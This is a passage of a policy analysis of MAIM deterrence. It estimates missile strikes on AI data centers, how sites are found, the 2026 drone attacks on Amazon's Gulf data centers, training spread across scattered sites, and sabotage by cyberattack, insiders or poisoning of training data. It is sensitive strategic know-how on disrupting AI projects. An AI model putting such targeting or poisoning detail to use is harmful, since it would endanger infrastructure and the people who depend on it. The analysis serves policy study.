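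If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of locating each of ten sites, its chance of locating all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. More missiles can't raise its chance of destroying all ten above that, because it can't target a site it hasn't found.

### Slowing a project takes fewer strikes

A state that feels threatened by a rival's AI project may not need to destroy every site. It might be satisfied with a delay long enough to catch up or to negotiate. If a fraction *f* of the chips survives and they work together as efficiently as before, a training run that would have taken *T* months takes *T* ÷ *f*. A four-month run on a quarter of the chips therefore takes sixteen months:

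4 ÷ 0.25 = 16

If an attacker destroyed 75% of the chips at the start of a four-month training run, the run would take 16 months, a delay of a year. A six-month delay would require destroying only 60% of the chips, since 4 ÷ 0.4 is ten months. If the attacker instead struck halfway through the run and the developer still had a saved copy of the model, the remaining two months of work would take eight months on a quarter of the chips, making the model six months late.

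These figures assume that the developer gets no replacement chips, which is doubtful. Epoch estimates that the five leading American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was running other companies' models, social media recommendations and cloud services. Developers already rent compute from one another, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In an emergency, a government could order cloud companies to hand over their chips. If the developer got back to half its original capacity, the sixteen months would fall to eight.

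The attacker might then have to strike the reserves as well. Destroying the five largest sites in Epoch's database would leave 94 others with 11.3 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the capacity lost. To cut the combined power of all 99 sites by three quarters, the attacker would have to destroy 11.8 gigawatts. Even if it struck the largest sites first, it would have to destroy between 17 and 67 of them, depending on how the power is divided among the smaller ones. On the illustrative assumptions above, a single salvo with a 95% chance of destroying them all would use between 85 and about 400 weapons. The database covers only about half of the world's AI compute.

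An attack on one developer could begin with two or three campuses and grow to dozens as the developer switched to other sites, provided that chips spread across those sites can train a single model. MAIM's threat is most practical against a project that needs one enormous cluster and has no comparable backup.

### Finding the sites, and knowing what they run

Large AI data centers are easy to recognize from above. Epoch's researchers look for three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation close by. In the United States, they can also read the air-quality permits that companies need for their diesel generators, which often list the generators' number and size. Foreign intelligence agencies can read the same permits and have better satellites.

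Epoch tracked Huawei's data center at Horinger building by building, even though public documents are harder to get in China. It judged that one hall was operating because satellite images showed cars parked in front and signs that the cooling tower fans were turning. If a private research group can do this with commercial images, a one-gigawatt campus above ground is close to impossible to hide.

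Smaller sites are much harder to find. Epoch acknowledges that its database is probably missing many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. Some bigger buildings are also inconspicuous. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside, though Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. Vogt and Kollars put the number of data centers worldwide at more than ten thousand, so a state that divided its chips among ordinary-looking ones would have many places to hide them.

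An attacker can know where a data center is without knowing how much computing it can do. In early November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, though its estimate of the site's power barely changed. Epoch had concluded that the halls contained a different mix of chips, many of them older or slower. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake, and the attacker might bomb a site much less important than it looked.

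Outsiders would have even more trouble establishing what the chips are used for. In an example from Jason Ross Arnold's August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a project that its developer has split among several laboratories and work sites. Arnold thinks this fragmentation could overwhelm both countries' intelligence services. He adds that chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can make up for a shortage of hardware.

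This critique is more convincing about the use of compute than about its location. China could easily find Colossus 2 but would have trouble telling whether the chips there were training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions, because the same hardware does both and a large campus can do both at once. Colossus 1 changed hands between two rival developers without the building having to change. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, recognizes the danger of hitting data centers that merely serve consumers, as Arnold notes. But satellites can't show how the chips are being used, so spies or inspectors would have to find out.

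### Chips abroad and in commercial clouds

A state's AI developers can use chips in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of all the compute they can use. This remote share is the least certain part of its estimate, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where the largest single uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance.

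ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals that far. The objection seems weak, because during training the chips communicate mainly with one another inside the data center, and a team in Beijing needs only to send instructions and data and receive results. A reader made a similar point in the article's comments and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad were the greater obstacle.

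To destroy this compute, the United States would have to bomb a country it had no quarrel with, and in some cases an American company's property. Ordering the company to close the account would be much simpler. China could not use such an order to cut off American developers' chips in other countries. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, and expect it to use diplomatic pressure if it wants to deny American companies their data centers in Johor.

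Ordinary commercial clouds create the same problem at home. A cloud company may serve banks, hospitals and an AI developer from the same data center halls, and it can move a customer's work elsewhere without telling anyone. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute in London, points out that cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or where each one's work runs. An attacker therefore can't reliably tell whether a site has a military use. The law of war forbids attacks on purely civilian sites and allows an attack on a mixed site only if the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. That is difficult to judge without knowing what the site does.

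### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI describes this as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Amazon initially reported on its status page that "objects" had struck a data center and caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Two days later, the company confirmed that drones were responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

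About 60 AWS services went down in the region, which disrupted banking, payments and consumer apps. Amazon had dispersed its equipment, but only to guard against accidents. It divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Fires rarely start in two data centers on the same day, but an attacker can easily hit two at once. The drones disabled two of the Emirati region's three zones together. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans, which relied on the other zones in the region.

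Dispersal over longer distances worked better. AWS advised customers to move to regions outside the conflict, and many did so within days. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were among those that recovered, according to the business news site EnterpriseAM. Other services were soon running from Amazon's data centers in Europe, Asia and the United States. EnterpriseAM itself had to move its pages and restore some missing data by hand from local copies. When it published its report, the app of ADCB, a large bank in Abu Dhabi, was still down.

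Amazon did not restore the buildings themselves. At the end of April, it expected full restoration to take several months, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. In September it gave up on part of the restoration. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. Amazon gave no recovery date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

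These repair times are encouraging for MAIM's proponents. A few cheap drones with small warheads shut down large commercial data centers for more than six months, without bunker-busting bombs or stealth aircraft. The damage may not explain all of the delay, since Amazon had good reason not to install expensive new equipment within range of the same drones.

Analysts were more favorable about dispersal across borders. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concluded that zones in one region offer limited protection when an attack destroys several facilities. RUSI said the strikes challenged the idea that a country's data is safest at home, and cited Ukraine, which kept expanding its digital public services under Russian bombardment. But RUSI also noted a weakness in relying on a global company. Iranian media published a list of "legitimate targets" that included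 the offices and infrastructure of American technology companies, so moving from one Amazon site to another may not protect a customer. About a month after the first attacks, another damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings it hit. Iran could still achieve much of what it probably wanted, because fires and outages were enough to frighten investors and show that it could hurt American companies. A state carrying out a maiming attack would need to know much more, because the attack would fail if it destroyed a data center running banking software while the training run continued elsewhere.

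The customers who escaped also had an easier task than an AI developer would. A delivery app needs a modest number of ordinary servers, and Amazon has spare ones on several continents. A developer that lost 100,000 advanced chips would have to find nearly as many elsewhere and take them from whoever was using them.

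## Can frontier models be trained across scattered sites?

Replacement chips at many small sites would help a developer only if the sites could train one model together. For years, most people in the field assumed that the largest models had to be trained in one enormous cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI development to become less centralized, but only in the far future. Experiments in 2026 suggest that this could happen sooner, although nobody has publicly trained a frontier model across dozens of distant sites.

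### Why training has favored one place

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, or weights, in many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter so that the model would have predicted the text better. To use many chips at once, engineers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so every copy changes in the same way. No group can start the next step until it has the average.

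The gradient is as long as the model itself. For a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, it comes to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link between two sites that carries 1 terabit per second would need this long for each exchange:

16 ÷ 1 = 16 seconds

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that each step of a very large future run would take about 5 seconds of computation. If the chips then had to wait 16 seconds for data from other sites, they would be idle three quarters of the time. Inside a data center, connections are shorter and so much faster that the wait hardly matters.

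A developer with distant sites can either build much faster links or have the sites exchange updates less often. If they exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the same 16 seconds averages 0.16 seconds per step, which slows a 5-second step by about 3%. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different text, and merging them badly makes the model worse.

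### Training with fewer exchanges

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known solution, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a way to train on "islands" of computing with poor connections between them. Every island starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps. It then sends the others the difference between its new parameters and the ones it started with. The islands average these differences, update the shared model and start another round.

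Suppose one parameter starts a round at 0.50, and two islands move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The average decrease is 0.04, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.46. DiLoCo instead treats the 0.04 as a direction to move in and adds some of the movement from earlier rounds. This momentum produces a much better model than simple averaging does. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

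Basic DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so the link sits unused for most of the round and then becomes a bottleneck. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep training. With 24 fragments and 24 steps per round, for example, each island sends one fragment per step.

Compression reduces the traffic further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting each transmitted number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09%. Cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%, which made the model useless. Another method, SparseLoCo, works with 2 bits. It sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, and each group of chips saves what it left out and adds it to later updates. This makes the updates about 146 times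 smaller.

In all these versions, every island must still wait for the slowest one. Google's 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes the wait. Each island sends its fragments to a central program, the synchronizer, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. An island that stops working misses some rounds and catches up when it returns.

Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with broken chips, which are a constant problem in very large clusters. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, even when the software could drop broken chips and carry on. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight islands reached 88%. The same design would help after an attack. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement of the work, reports that training continued after losing entire islands. The synchronizer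 is an obvious target, but it runs on ordinary processors, so a developer could probably restart it elsewhere from a saved copy.

### The largest runs so far

The main published experiments differ greatly in what they tested. For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the last column gives the share of time the chips spent computing.

| Run | Parameters | Chips and places | Links between them | Efficiency |
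|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of 8 chips | Internet | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 17 groups of at least 8 chips | Internet, 500 megabits per second down and 110 up | 94.5% |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test (2026) | 12 billion | 8 islands in four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | About as fast as in one data center |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 single chips in five US data centers | Internet | About 65% of data center speed |
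| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 20 groups of 8 chips | 1 gigabit per second, simulated | Final error measure of 4.20, against 3.90 for conventional training |

Covenant-72B is the most convincing of these as a complete training run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text. The result shows that training over the internet works, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it doesn't show that such training is close to the frontier. An earlier internet run, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24.2% on the same test, about what guessing would achieve. Its developer, Nous Research, presented the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as proof that such training was possible and said it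 would now concentrate on performance.

The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report look too low. Each group of eight chips spent 70 seconds exchanging updates after every 20 minutes of computation. But downloading 19 compressed updates, each about 2 gigabytes for a model of this size, would take a group ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The speed limit probably applied to each chip rather than each group. Even with a ten-minute wait, the chips would have been busy more than 60% of the time.

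The Orion-100B and DiLoCoX runs involved more parameters but much less training. Cruz calls the first run early pretraining in *Orion-100B*, and TAO Daily reports in *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* that it used just 48 A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. At the reported efficiency, those chips would need about 700 years to perform 10^26 operations, roughly the amount used to train a recent frontier model. The DiLoCoX test lasted only 4,000 steps, according to 0G, a company that promotes the method. DiLoCoX is notable mainly because China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, helped develop it.

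Google's test is the closest to what a large developer would do, since it used real data centers in the Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. Google announced that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a conventional run across these sites would reserve extra bandwidth for it, and they did not. The more useful result is that training was almost as fast with the islands scattered as with all of them in one building.

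### Linked campuses with one owner

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends calling training across many sites "distributed" when the sites have one owner and "decentralized" when they have many. Most writers use "decentralized" for both, but the two have very different prospects. A single owner can choose the sites, connect them with private cable and buy identical chips.

Large companies already train models across multiple data centers. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that training at a single site, the usual method, was approaching a breaking point because of limits on power, permits and construction. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. The same article quotes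 Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, about 100 times larger than the one that produced xAI's Grok 4, and divided it among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange full gradients at every step instead of using DiLoCo.

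Such a ring would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable. Sending the gradient would take about 0.19 seconds, and the distance would add 0.02 or 0.03 seconds. Each training step would take nearly 5 seconds, so these delays would lengthen a 100-day run by at most 5 days. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and servers, so bandwidth is no barrier for a company that can afford a frontier data center.

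Companies still prefer giant campuses when they can get the electricity. A network of sites has more points of failure, requires permits in many places and makes the software more complicated. It could also become a disadvantage if a new training method required sites to exchange data faster. But utilities are reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one customer, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take more than 55 months. Epoch expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link them for training runs above 10 gigawatts. This would disperse their chips somewhat even without concern about missile attacks.

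Linked campuses can train frontier models, but they protect a project much less than one would expect from the number of sites. Each campus is large and easy to find. In a run that exchanges gradients at every step, losing any one campus stops training until engineers reconfigure the run to use the others. The private cables between campuses are also vulnerable, although crews can usually repair a cut cable within days.

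### Volunteers on the internet

Volunteer networks, at the other extreme, would be very hard to bomb because anyone with suitable chips can join from anywhere and later leave. At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B at some point, and new ones quickly replaced those who dropped out.

Their problem is size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B used:

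6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

Grok 4 took about a thousand times more. Epoch AI found a similar gap in late 2025, when the largest active network had about 1/300 of the useful speed of a leading data center. The largest volunteer runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, volunteers would catch up in about five and a half years.

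Epoch thinks networks that pool chips from many participants are unlikely to train frontier models before 2030, because they would struggle to attract enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein-simulation network Folding@home, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Networks can attract much more hardware when participants earn money. Bitcoin's mining equipment, for example, cost around $30 billion.

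A government seeking superintelligence would have little use for such a network because it would have to share the model with strangers, some of whom might work for its rival. The experiments matter to MAIM because they show how little bandwidth training needs, which would help a government that owned all the sites spread training across them.

### Dozens of sites run by a state

No state is publicly known to have trained a large model across dozens of protected sites. Such a network would fall between the other two cases. The state could give every site thousands of chips and a good connection, as a company would, but it might avoid laying huge private cables that foreign satellites or spies could trace.

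Training a frontier model across scattered sites may not require specially built cables. Douillard and colleagues calculated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, assuming that each training step takes 5 seconds and that the chips spend 95% of their time computing. The training method Decoupled DiLoCo, with 4-bit compression, needed 0.17 gigabits per second. A trillion-parameter model is 200 times larger, so it would need about 34 gigabits per second if bandwidth grows in proportion to model size. Data centers often have faster connections than that for ordinary business.

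Lost learning efficiency could matter more than bandwidth. Each island learns separately for part of the time, so a model trained on many islands may need more compute to become equally good. Using results from 2025, Epoch AI estimates that a run on eight islands needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run on one to get the same result. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, twenty islands would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one, and fifty would need about 2.1 times. A state could supply the extra compute, but needing it would be a serious handicap in a close race.

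Google's newer results are better. Its 9-billion-parameter models trained across eight islands scored 68.0 on a set of text tests, against 67.8 for conventional training on the same amount of text. They scored slightly lower on images, at 55.3 against 56.2. Results with sixteen islands were also slightly worse, though the researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce the difference. These models were far smaller than frontier models, so nobody outside the leading companies knows whether there would be a penalty at a trillion parameters.

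Decoupled DiLoCo would also let a state use whatever chips it could get. Google trained one model on two generations of its own chips, with the slowest islands 18% behind the fastest, and the model was no worse than when every island waited for the slowest. This would help China, whose data centers contain a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. A state could also add civilian data centers for part of a run. In one experiment, Google quadrupled the computing power for half of the work, and the run finished in 62% of the usual time.

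An attack would then slow training instead of stopping it. The earlier strike calculations assumed that surviving chips could keep working together efficiently. These methods make that assumption plausible for sites in different regions, but not certain, because Google's simulated failures were mostly brief and random. A missile campaign would remove sites permanently and probably damage power lines and cables at the same time.

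### Reinforcement learning and automated research

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and each copy of the model can do this without exchanging data with the others.

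A site that produces attempts needs only recent weights, problems to work on and a way to send back its answers. The answers are text, so they use little bandwidth. The weights of a trillion-parameter model come to 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can deliver in about 27 minutes. The site can keep working with the old weights during the transfer, because this kind of training tolerates attempts from a model that is a few updates out of date.

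In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, across scattered sites. Epoch AI says that more than 800 machines were involved, and that those producing attempts at training problems used four times as much compute as those updating the model. A state could do the same by keeping the updates at one or two well-protected sites and scattering the rest of the work.

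Automated research would be even easier to spread out. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent chips. A thousand such servers could each hold a copy that reads results, writes code or plans experiments. The copies would exchange messages, code and data, much as human researchers do, and ordinary internet connections could carry most of this traffic.

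Dispersal is a problem for MAIM because intelligence recursion, the activity its proponents most want to deter, consists largely of automated research, which can be spread across many sites. A strike on one large site can halt a conventional pretraining run. But if a recursion were spread evenly over fifty sites, destroying one would eliminate only about 2% of the AI copies doing the research. The loss of progress might be even smaller, because the developer could drop the least promising experiments first.

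A recursion would still need some large clusters, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. If each generation of AI had to pretrain its successor from scratch, the recursion would regularly have to repeat pretraining, which is the hardest stage to scatter. The recursion would be much less exposed to sabotage if most improvements came from reinforcement learning or better ways of using an existing model. Sabotage might then have to come early, before the developer had a model good enough to do the research and had copied it to many places.

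### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms make dispersal easier by reducing the number of chips a given model requires. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

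An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves perhaps 30% of that. Finishing 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would therefore take:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^14 × 8,640,000) ≈ 39,000 chips

That is less than 3% of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch's database. If a state divided the run among twenty sites and the full 1.8-fold penalty applied, it would need about 70,000 chips, or 3,500 at each site. At the same ratio of power to compute as VNET's campus in Ulanqab, each site would draw around 6 megawatts. Thousands of ordinary data centers are larger, and Epoch already misses many sites below 100 megawatts in its satellite searches.

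backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so there is no large hidden cost on top. It also brings volunteers closer, since 10^26 operations is only about 210 times what Covenant-72B used. At 20-fold growth a year, they would cover that gap in less than two years, though the frontier would have moved on by then.

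A rival with 39,000 chips could not necessarily build a Claude model. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another developer would need more compute unless it discovered or stole the same methods. Anthropic's statement also covered only "most" of its models, and a reply to the LessWrong post points out that the largest ones may well have exceeded 10^26.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $185 million, or about 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to other training runs, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic uses many of the experiments to find the algorithms that make the final run so cheap.

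Large clusters remain valuable even as the compute needed for each model falls, because a developer with ten times as many chips can test more ideas and apply the same efficient methods to a larger model. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research, but expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

Whether dispersal undermines MAIM depends largely on what a state is trying to achieve. If the state has to stay ahead of a rival that keeps its giant data center campuses, dispersal could make it lose the race. If it only needs an AI that can take over AI research, the compute required may keep falling until a few dozen modest sites are enough.

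## Could cyberattacks, insiders or supply cuts succeed where strikes would not?

A few dozen modest sites might be too many to bomb and too ordinary to find, but they would all still run software, employ people and need chips from a small number of factories. MAIM's proponents answer critics by pointing to these weaknesses, which hardening and dispersal do not remove. Hendrycks and Khoja stress the lax security at AI companies and the fragile supply of the best chips. Hendrycks also told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the ability to mount cyberattacks on data centers should serve as a deterrent. If cyberattacks, insiders or supply cuts work, missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and it matters much less whether a state can protect its data centers from them.

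The table compares the main routes. The delays are rough judgments, since no state is publicly known to have crippled a rival's frontier AI project.

| Route | Does burial weaken it? | Does dispersal weaken it? | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with training | No | Only if sites use different software and data | Weeks to months |
| Cyberattack on equipment | Hardly | Yes, if equipment and operators differ | Days to months |
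| Insider | Slightly, because guards can search people at a few entrances | Not if the insider's work reaches every site | Weeks to months |
| Cutting chip supplies | No | No, because scattered training needs more chips | Almost none at first, possibly years if the cut comes early |

### Damage that a developer can undo

David Abecassis of MIRI doubted in April 2025 that sabotage could do enough harm to stop a project. Developers measure a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference long before the run ended and restore a copy saved before the interference began. An attack meant to destroy chips would have to reach nearly all of them, although they may differ in design and belong to different organizations. Abecassis expects the defenders to spot such an attack partway through and protect the remaining chips, by turning off the power if necessary.

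The time a developer loses to tampering depends mostly on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose a saboteur starts corrupting a four-month training run at the end of the first month, and engineers discover this two months later. They restore the copy saved at the end of the first month and lose two months of work. If they need another month to find the cause, the model is three months late. If they had noticed after two days, they would have lost little more than the time spent investigating. Even if they had to repeat the whole run, the delay would be about five months, still short of the six that Delaney used as a measure.

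The delay could grow if the developers stopped trusting their own systems. Once they knew that someone had tampered with one run, they would have to work out which saved copies, training data and employees they could still trust. Training runs can also give poor results without sabotage, so a patient saboteur might hold a project back for a long time while its researchers blamed their own ideas. Abecassis's objection is weaker against such slow damage, but the saboteur would have to keep the damage small enough for the researchers to mistake it for bad luck.

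Scattered sites usually train on the same data, which gives a saboteur another way to reach all of them. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research showing that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model barely rises with the size of the training set, so contamination takes little effort. However, the best-known experiments planted narrow faults, which would not prevent a model from doing AI research. The article also describes a model of AI rivalry from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, but that model is purely qualitative and does not estimate how much delay poisoning would cause.

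Abecassis also mentions two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed progress, but Abecassis had never seen it stop progress, even when players used unrestricted cyberattacks or missiles. This is weak evidence, because the outcomes depend on what the games' designers and players believe about sabotage.

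### What Stuxnet achieved

As a precedent, Abecassis cites the Stuxnet worm, which probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have at Iran's Natanz plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from inspection data that about 1,000 centrifuges broke in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak:

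1,000 ÷ 8,692 ≈ 11.5%

The figure is about right as a share of all installed centrifuges, but it understates the worm's effect on those it could damage. Stuxnet worked by changing the speed of spinning centrifuges, and 2,788 of the centrifuges at Natanz were in a section that Iran had not yet started up. About 17% of the remaining 5,904 broke. If nearly all the breakage was in the one section that was visibly affected, about a third of the 2,952 centrifuges there broke. Some may have failed for other reasons, since this type could break at a rate of 10% a year in normal use.

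The attackers may not have wanted to destroy more. An earlier version of Stuxnet attacked six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a section, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute suggests this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the plant's operators suspicious. Albright and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy the whole plant quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to set Iran back and stay hidden.

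The 11% therefore suggests that saboteurs who want to stay hidden have to limit the damage, but it is not a limit on what a cyberattack can do. This is a problem for MAIM because losing a third of its chips would turn a developer's four-month training run into a six-month one, which might not stop a bid for dominance.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to two years. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence easily refutes claims that the worm stalled the program. In February 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium,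 as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of this uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In November 2009, all 18 groups of centrifuges in the damaged section were enriching uranium or ready to do so. By late August 2010, only 12 were. Yet the plant as a whole produced more enriched uranium per month after the breakage than before it. Stuxnet seems to have delayed one plant's growth by most of a year, with little or no loss of enriched uranium. Iran's caution may explain part of the delay, because it shut down many groups for months to prevent further damage, according to the Iran Times.

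Stuxnet supports the argument by MAIM's proponents that burying a facility may not protect it from cyberattack. The main halls at Natanz were underground, and their control systems had no internet connection. The worm still got in, probably on a removable drive that an employee carried in without knowing it was infected.

Chips would be harder to destroy remotely than centrifuges. Even a blackout probably wrecked some centrifuges at Natanz in 2021, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, but most chips would survive one.

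An attack that causes only a modest delay may lead the victim to protect itself better. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Did Stuxnet Succeed?* (2010) noted that Iran had admitted to building a network of smaller, fortified enrichment plants with separate electronics. Iran was already building its fortified plant at Fordow before it discovered Stuxnet, so the worm can't have been the original reason for this approach. But according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), Barzashka thinks Stuxnet exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden and may have encouraged Iran to improve its security.

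### When scattered sites fail together

A single software flaw can expose every site that uses the software, however far apart the sites are.

Suppose a state has twenty equal sites, and a cyberattack has a 40% chance of working against any given software system. If all the sites use the same system, the attacker has a 40% chance of disabling all twenty. If the state divides them equally among four unrelated systems, the attacker has to succeed four times:

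0.4^4 ≈ 2.6%

The chance that at least one group of five sites fails rises to 87% (1 − 0.6^4), but the average loss is eight sites with or without variety. Variety therefore makes partial failures more common and total failure very unlikely. A developer that can keep training on the surviving sites would gladly accept that trade-off.

A real project would probably fall between these extremes. Engineers training one model across many sites want the sites to be as similar as possible, and most large clusters depend on a few suppliers for chips and the software that runs them. But varied equipment can help protect against cyberattacks. At Natanz, Stuxnet attacked only where it found enough of two particular types of power equipment, and Albright and colleagues thought that equipment from other suppliers might have protected parts of the plant. China's mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips is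 inconvenient for its engineers but could protect its data centers in a similar way.

Decentralized training also creates a new weakness, since a compromised site could spread bad updates to the other sites unless the developer checked each update before merging it.

### Insiders

Cutting a site off from the internet does not protect it from its own staff. Federal News Network (2026) gives the example of an administrator who can still log in at a console inside an isolated system. An insider could also carry out an attack that hackers had prepared elsewhere.

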